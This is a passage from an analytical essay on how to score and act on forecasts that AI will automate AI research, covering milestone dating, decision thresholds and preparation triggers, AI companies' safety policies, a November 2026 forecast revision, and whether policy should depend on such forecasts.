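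Access to one company also isn't enough to resolve a forecast about whichever company is leading. OpenAI or Google could have an SC even if METR finds none at Anthropic.

### Dating a hidden or gradual arrival

An unreleased model can be dated by when training ended, when staff began using it, or when the evaluator learned of it. METR dated such models by when most Anthropic employees could use them. This suits milestones about a company's research, because a model can't speed up research before researchers have it. For an SC, early access for even a few dozen engineers might be enough to speed up research.

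The evaluator should date every model the same way. Suppose the company's older models reached its staff two months before their public release. If the evaluator dates those models by release and the newest one by staff access, 12 months of progress will appear to have taken 10, and a company moving at a constant pace will seem to have sped up by 20%.

A sudden jump can also look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose an index normally rises 10 points a year, and a single model adds 10 extra points. The index rises 20 points that year, as it would if the pace had doubled. Six months later the difference is clearer, because the index has risen only 5 more points after a jump but 10 after a doubling. Based only on Anthropic's public models, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a jump of this kind. Brinsa writes that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely.

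But waiting for more data can date the milestone too late. If the pace rises steadily from 1x in October 2025 to 2x in October 2026 and 3x a year after that, a 12-month average won't reach 2x until April 2027. A three-month average gets there in mid-November 2026, but random differences between models affect it much more. METR said it might have underestimated the acceleration, partly because some growth rates had risen further in recent months, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of its report.

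Evaluators sometimes learn only afterwards that a milestone has arrived. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of this possibility 113 days after 15 July.

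A judge can give two dates, one for when the milestone probably arrived and one for when someone established that it had. The judge should score forecasts on the arrival date. If that date is uncertain, the judge can publish the probability that the milestone had arrived by each deadline and use those probabilities to weight the scores. For example, METR's estimate of 1.9x, with its interval, implies roughly a 40% chance that Anthropic's benchmark progress had doubled by October 2026, ignoring the other uncertainties. A forecaster who gave this a 60% chance would get a Brier score of 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.28, while one who gave it 40% would get 0.24.

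This is fairer than forcing a yes or no, but it rewards forecasters for guessing the judge's opinion. The judge should therefore set a date, perhaps a year after the deadline, to make a final ruling using any records released by then.

### False and late declarations

How much proof a judge demands determines whether they are more likely to declare the milestone too early or too late. METR's interval runs from 21% below its estimate to 47% above it. If later estimates are equally uncertain, a judge who declares a doubling as soon as the interval includes 2x will do so at an estimate of about 1.4x, while one who waits until the whole interval is above 2x will do so at about 2.5x. If the pace rises by 1x a year, those declarations would come about 14 months apart.

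An early-warning threshold is meant to give people time to prepare, so the cautious approach is to act once a crossing is plausible. By that standard, Anthropic's public "not yet" in August was probably too reassuring, because the company considered a crossing plausible in its private report. Someone scoring forecasts, however, has no reason to prefer dating the crossing too early over dating it too late, and should use the most likely date or the weighted score.

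A false declaration of the AC might look like this. In March 2028, a company announces that AI wrote every line of code it added that quarter. Its engineers still write the instructions, throw away bad versions and restart agents that get stuck, and the company is still hiring more engineers. When an evaluator asks one division to work for three months without engineers, unfinished projects pile up. Until that test, forecasters who had predicted a later date would look wrong, and other evaluators might stop testing.

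A declaration is late when the company keeps describing its AI as an assistant after the milestone has arrived. Its engineers review less and less of the code and move to other work, but no single month seems different enough to announce. Suppose an evaluator checks the logs in March 2028 and finds that no engineer has had to correct an agent since August 2027. The evaluator should date the AC to that month and rescore the forecasts, including any that counted as failures when 2027 ended without an announcement.

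## Acting on a forecast that has not been scored

A judge can take months to decide whether an automated coder (AC) has arrived, and forecasters lose little by waiting for the ruling. People who need to prepare for an AC have to act before then, using forecasts that nobody has scored. How accurate those forecasts need to be depends on what people are using them to decide.

Suppose an AI company is considering a security upgrade, to stop thieves from copying a superhuman coder (SC). The upgrade costs C, an SC would cause harm L if the company did nothing, and the upgrade averts a share r of that harm. If the chance of an SC is p, the upgrade averts harm worth prL on average, so the company should buy it when

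p > C ÷ (rL).

Here p is the chance that an SC arrives after the upgrade could be ready but before the company would have upgraded anyway. If the upgrade costs $100 million, the harm is $5 billion and the upgrade averts 20% of it, the threshold for p is 10%. A forecaster who puts p at 15% expects the upgrade to avert $150 million of harm, and one who puts it at 50% expects $500 million. Both should buy the upgrade, because both amounts exceed its cost.

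Real forecasters can be in the same position. Jurkovic's forecast implied a 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and FutureSearch's implied 13%, both above 10%.

More drastic actions usually have higher thresholds. These examples keep the harm at $5 billion:

| Action | Cost | Share of harm averted | Threshold | At 15% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an emergency plan | $5 million | 2% | 5% | Act | Act |
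| Upgrade security | $100 million | 20% | 10% | Act | Act |
| Delay the next model by six months | $1 billion | 50% | 40% | Don't act | Act |

Only the delay requires the company to find out which forecaster is closer to the truth.

The other inputs are guesses too. If the upgrade would avert only 5% of the harm, its threshold rises from 10% to 40%. The company could learn more about how much harm the upgrade would avert by hiring people to try to steal a model than by commissioning another forecast.

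### When another reading is worth paying for

A new proxy reading helps with a decision only if some possible result would change it. Suppose a test gives a high result 60% of the time if an SC is near and 20% of the time if it isn't. A high result is then three times as likely if an SC is near, and a low result is half as likely. For the security upgrade, with its 10% threshold, the test has these effects:

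| Chance before the test | After a high result | After a low result | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 3% | A high result means buying the upgrade |
| 15% | 35% | 8% | A low result means not buying it |
| 30% | 56% | 18% | None |
| 50% | 75% | 33% | None |

Someone whose forecast is 30% should buy the upgrade whatever the test result, even if they find the result fascinating. The forecasters at 15% and 50% currently agree about the upgrade, but could disagree once they see the result.

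A company that starts at 5% has a 22% chance of a high result. After a high result, the upgrade is worth on average $36 million more than it costs, so the test is worth about $8 million. Timing engineers on 50 six-week coding tasks would cost slightly more than that, a little under $9 million, but two companies in this position could profitably split the cost.

All of this depends on the factor of three, which nobody can measure because nobody has tested a system known to be close to an SC. If a high result were only 1.5 times as likely when an SC is near, it would raise a forecaster's probability from 5% to 7%, which isn't enough to justify the upgrade.

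### Setting a trigger before the milestone

Preparation takes time, so a company that waits for a proxy to reach the milestone's level will start too late. It can instead choose a trigger, a lower reading at which it will begin. If the proxy doubles every D months and preparation takes T months, then

trigger = critical level ÷ 2^(T/D).

For coding uplift, uplift minus 1 is the quantity that doubles. Kokotajlo's inputs in August 2026 were a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20x at the AC, so the critical level is 19. Twelve months before the AC is 2.4 doublings earlier, when the quantity would be lower by a factor of 5.3, or about 3.6. Adding back the 1, the company should start preparing at an uplift of about 4.6x.

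| Doubling time | Time needed to prepare | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 6 months | 9.3x |
| 5 months | 12 months | 4.6x |
| 5 months | 24 months | 1.7x |
| 3.5 months | 12 months | 2.8x |
| 8 months | 12 months | 7.7x |

Kokotajlo thought uplift was already 2x in August. By his estimate, a company that needed two years was late, but one that needed a year could wait until May 2027, when uplift would reach the 4.6x trigger. If uplift in August was really 4x, the average answer in Anthropic's April survey, it would have reached 4.6x in late September 2026. If it was 1.04x, it would not reach 4.6x until April 2029.

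A cautious company can lower the trigger to allow for errors like these. If measured uplift minus 1 might be only half its true value, the company can halve 3.6 to 1.8, which lowers the trigger to 2.8x and gives it five more months. Suppose starting five months earlier costs another $10 million, and having the upgrade ready in time averts $1 billion of harm. Starting earlier is then worthwhile if it cuts by more than one percentage point the chance that an SC arrives before the upgrade is ready.

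Allowing for every possible error at once can set the trigger so low that it has already been reached. With the halved reading and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the trigger falls to 1.9x, below Kokotajlo's estimate for August. Choosing this trigger would mean starting immediately, so a company should first check that it wants to do so.

If the company measures uplift only every six months, uplift could pass the trigger the day after a measurement, so the company should add six months to the preparation time. That lowers the 12-month trigger from 4.6x to 2.6x.

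Proxy drift can raise or lower the appropriate trigger. Staff surveys probably overstate uplift, which is a reason to set a higher trigger for them. Trials understate uplift when developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, so those trials need a lower trigger. If that bias grows, measured uplift could stop rising, and the trigger might never go off.

A trigger can also lie beyond the range in which the test works. Kokotajlo thought an AC would need an 80% time horizon of one year, and that the horizon would double every four months. A trigger meant to give 12 months' warning would therefore be a horizon of an eighth of a year, or 250 working hours, which is far longer than any METR has measured reliably. A company using this proxy should add a backup date, such as the month when the old trend would reach 250 hours, and act then unless a valid measurement shows that the horizon is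 still below that level.

### Commitments in the companies' safety policies

AI companies have published if-then commitments like this. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to define each level, and the tests for its warning signs, before its models reached the level below. It also planned to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective computing power.

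A promise like that makes early triggers possible, because the tests exist before anyone needs them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Anthropic released its first ASL-3 model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, the policy then in force gave general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date, and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

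In 2026 Anthropic weakened the policy further. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company no longer commits to withholding potentially unsafe models once a competitor has released one. Anthropic argued that, with so much competition, following the old rule blindly would not make the world safer. Holden Karnofsky, who supported the change, thinks specific commitments were the wrong approach and prefers ambitious goals. Zvi thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, though he gives it credit for saying so beforehand.

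The new version adds some procedures. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and keeps a public roadmap of its safety plans, and its leaders and board can veto big advances in capability. But Zvi calls the document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and the company can rewrite it whenever it likes.

A fixed calendar also works less well for a trigger when progress speeds up. At the old average rate of about 35-fold a year, effective computing power grows fourfold in 4.7 months. At twice that rate it takes 2.3 months, so the 2023 rule would have automatically made testing more frequent. If reports come every six months and the pace doubles, as much happens between two reports as used to happen in a year.

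Anthropic still has its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, a doubling of the pace of its research. Rodriguez explains that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development. Since that work is due by the time the threshold is met, the company needs an earlier trigger for starting it. If the work takes six months and the pace of progress is rising by 1x a year, Anthropic should start when the pace reaches 1.5x. Its estimate in September was "at least 1.5x". *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional essay by Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, reports that a few weeks later Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

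OpenAI and Google DeepMind have rules of their own:

| Policy | If | Then | Early enough to prepare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A model reaches one safety level | The next level and its warning signs are already defined | Yes, if Anthropic keeps the promise |
| Anthropic, 2026 | AI fits two years of progress into one | Stronger security and monitoring are already in place | Only if work starts well before |
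| OpenAI, April 2025 | AI acts as a very good assistant engineer for every researcher (High) | OpenAI applies stricter security | Perhaps, since High comes before Critical |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | AI research is automated or five times as fast (Critical) | OpenAI halts development until it has set adequate safeguards | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A model passes an "alert threshold" | The company assesses it more closely | Yes, by design |

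DeepMind's alert threshold is the closest to the formula, because it is meant to warn that a model could become dangerous before the next round of tests. OpenAI has to rely on its High rating for that warning. therandomarchivist's *2027*, a personal blog post, names Astra 6.2 as the model that received the rating in November. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

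The most important gap for an SC may be in the rules for models that a company uses only internally. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. One is that Anthropic has written a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules about internal use. An SC would probably work inside a company for months before any release, so a rule that applies only at release would come too late. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model.

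### The forecast revision of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of its forecasters, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI that could automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

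The forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the right probability to use depends on the decision. Suppose the chance of a SAR in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or about 48%. A company planning its security should use 48%. A government deciding whether to impose a slowdown should compare the 60% with the 10%, because the difference is the effect a slowdown would have.

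From METR's estimate, the forecasters calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup at least that large by November. By this measure, AI's effect on research was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August the scenario's predictions overall had been coming true at only 70% to 90% of the predicted pace.

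Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of extending the new data:

| Method | Forecast date of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
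| Keep only the model's runs that reach 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Almost all of these dates fall in 2027, but the methods use much of the same evidence. The first two methods don't seem to depend on METR's estimate, and they give the latest or nearly the latest dates. Both use figures from Anthropic or its staff.

The earliest date comes from filtering the model, which discards more than 96% of its simulated futures in Kokotajlo's version. In the remaining runs, AI happened to be unusually good at research. If that is why METR found such a high figure, the filtered forecast makes sense. It would be much too early if the figure were high for a reason the model leaves out, such as Anthropic catching up after a slow year. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted dates became later.

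One indirect measurement could reasonably justify a large change in the forecast, but mainly for a forecaster who had never fully trusted the model. Suppose METR was ten times as likely to get its estimate if the true speed-up was at least 1.7x as it was if the speed-up was lower. A forecaster who had given 1.7x or more a 4% chance should then raise that to 29%. Another forecaster might have thought there was a one-in-three chance that the model was badly wrong, and given 1.7x or more a 30% chance if it was and a 4% chance if it wasn't. She would have started at about 13% and should move to 59%.

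A factor of ten may also be generous. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR had two explanations for why its estimate fell to 1.4x when it included other companies' models. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. If the earlier scores were too low, the acceleration is smaller than it looks.

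If the lower estimate is right and AI caused only half of the speed-up, as Tadepalli's argument suggests, AI's contribution is 1 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 1.2x. That would be within the range of 1.15x to 1.3x that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Even if the 1.7x speed-up is real, it might not keep growing. METR saw no serious bottleneck ahead, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, written in September, Naam estimates that AI's effect on its own development would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

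Lifland and colleagues said they had published in a hurry because the matter was urgent, and that the modelling might contain mistakes, though they thought these were very unlikely to change their main conclusions. They also said they had no firm view of why their model had been wrong, which makes it hard to know how to correct it. METR's estimate was a good reason to move the dates earlier, but by itself it is weak support for moving a median from 2030 to 2027. Lifland and colleagues said METR's report was the largest single influence, but that they had other evidence too.

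The revision made no difference to many decisions. Anyone who would start preparing at a 10% chance of a SAR by the end of 2028 should already have been preparing in August, based on Kokotajlo's forecast. The revision did matter for expensive actions, such as the industry-wide pause that Lifland and colleagues now recommend. The quality of METR's evidence matters most for these decisions.

### Whether the evidence was already there

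Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter followed the debate closely, agreed with the direction of the change but thought people should have made a large part of it months earlier. He asked what they had expected METR to find, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time that AI was speeding up their research, and Anthropic had published its estimate of at least 1.5x six weeks before METR's report.

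Epoch AI had also published strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures of AI capability it tested. However, it attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That speedup could have happened without AI doing any AI research.

People also saw some of the evidence and didn't believe it. In a discussion that wunan started on the forum LessWrong, one commenter noted that an earlier Anthropic system card gave a median self-reported uplift of 2x among heavy users, and a mean above 3x. Another replied, "I basically just don't believe it", and cited METR's finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

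That was a fair reason for doubt at the time. An outside group that has seen the company's data is more credible than a staff survey, so it was reasonable for METR's report to change people's minds more than Anthropic's claims had. But the doubters could have given the claims some weight. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that the staff were roughly right should have adjusted their forecast partway toward the claims before November, and would then have had less to adjust afterwards.

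Zvi put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Assuming nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

Spreading the effort is often better than betting on one date. Suppose a foundation has $40 million for AI safety research, the money helps only if spent shortly before a SAR arrives, and a SAR will arrive in either 2027 or 2030. Quadrupling the spending in a year only doubles the benefit, so spending $40 million in the right year does 1.41 times as much good as spending $20 million. If the foundation divides its money equally between the two years, it always gets the benefit of $20 million. Spending everything in 2027 provides 1.41 times that benefit if a SAR arrives then and nothing otherwise,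 so the foundation needs to be more than 71% confident in 2027 to expect more benefit from this than from dividing the money.

Some plans can't be divided this way. A researcher either leaves a degree course or stays, and a government either signs a treaty or doesn't. Both can still prefer options that are easy to reverse, such as taking a year's leave instead of dropping out.

### Should policy depend on such forecasts?

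Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments shouldn't rely on forecasts like these. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier drivers, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from a well-tested theory. Forecasters estimating the chance that AI causes human extinction have no past cases or accepted theory to use, only personal judgement, and nobody can check their skill at predicting a unique event. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of numbers that reasonable people can reject.

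Their essay is about extinction, but most of the argument applies to the SC as well.

Narayanan and Kapoor also forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises. An invention has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and then organisations and laws have to change around it. Each step depends on lessons from real use, which take time. Waymo's self-driving cars, for example, had taken about 20 years to develop and in 2025 still didn't offer rides on freeways or in snow. Most work isn't much like chess, which an AI learned in only hours by playing against itself.

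This view doesn't rule out an early SC, since AI could automate coding at one company long before it changed the rest of the economy. But like the AI Futures Project's forecast, it is a prediction that nobody can score yet.

The usual reply to critics is that doing nothing also relies on a forecast. If a measure is worthwhile whenever the chance of an SC exceeds 10%, a government that weighs the costs and benefits and rejects it is acting as if the chance is lower. Calling the forecasts unreliable doesn't avoid the choice, because evidence that casts doubt on a 50% forecast doesn't show that the true chance is 5%.

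This reply is less convincing when a measure heavily burdens people who haven't agreed to it. A government that halts an industry owes the public a better explanation than a few forecasters' median estimates, even if a company can risk its own $100 million on a guess. Dean Ball worries that fear of AI improving itself will lead governments to block progress in fields such as medicine, but he still supports laws to keep people in control of how AI companies develop AI.

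Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that would help under many different forecasts, such as stronger defences against cyberattacks and more public information about AI. In November 2025, they and several *AI 2027* authors published a list of points they agreed on. Both groups supported transparency and auditing of AI companies, and thought governments should get better at tracking what the companies are doing.

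Measures like these have small enough downsides to be worthwhile even at a low probability, which is probably why people with such different forecasts can agree on them. A long pause has much larger downsides. Suppose a government would order a pause at a probability of 40%, and the forecasts it takes seriously range from 5% to 70%. The average of those forecasts isn't reliable enough to settle the question, but the government can still pay for better evidence and pass a law now that lets it order a pause quickly if an agreed trigger occurs.

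### What to publish with the forecast

A median date alone isn't enough for decisions like these. The table shows what else forecasters could publish, using an AC and Kokotajlo's inputs from August 2026 as the example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | AI agents using 5% of the leading company's computing power match its human coders working without AI, in a three-month trial |
| Probabilities | The chance of an AC by the end of each year from 2026 to 2035 |
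| Conditions | No halt to the largest training runs of more than 90 days, with a separate estimate of how likely such a halt is |
| Proxy and threshold | Coding uplift, now 2x, with uplift minus 1 doubling every 5 months until uplift reaches 20x |
| Expected readings | 3.3x in February 2027 and 6.3x in August 2027 |
| Signs that would change the forecast | A February reading above 4.3x (a doubling time under 3.5 months) or below 2.7x (over 8 months) |
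| Revision schedule | The first week of every quarter, and within two weeks of a reading outside that range |

Readers with different thresholds and preparation times can each find the figure they need in the year-by-year probabilities. They can use the estimated probability of a halt to work out the overall chance from the conditional one.

If forecasters publish their expected readings in advance, they can't decide afterwards that they had expected almost any result. They should also name the measurement the readings will come from, because otherwise a trial that finds 1.2x and a staff survey that finds 4x could each seem to prove someone right.

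When forecasters revise a forecast, they should show how much of the change came from new data and how much from a new method. They can do this by first running the old model on the new data. This would also help readers who use the forecast as a trigger for spending, since a change in method alone is a poor reason to start.

Regular revisions matter most when little has happened. If forecasters publish only after striking news, readers rarely hear about the quiet months that should have moved the dates later. The AI Futures Project published updates in April, August and November 2026, and the November one came within a week of METR's report. A short update on a fixed date in January would show how much of the November revision the forecasters still accept after more time to check their modelling.
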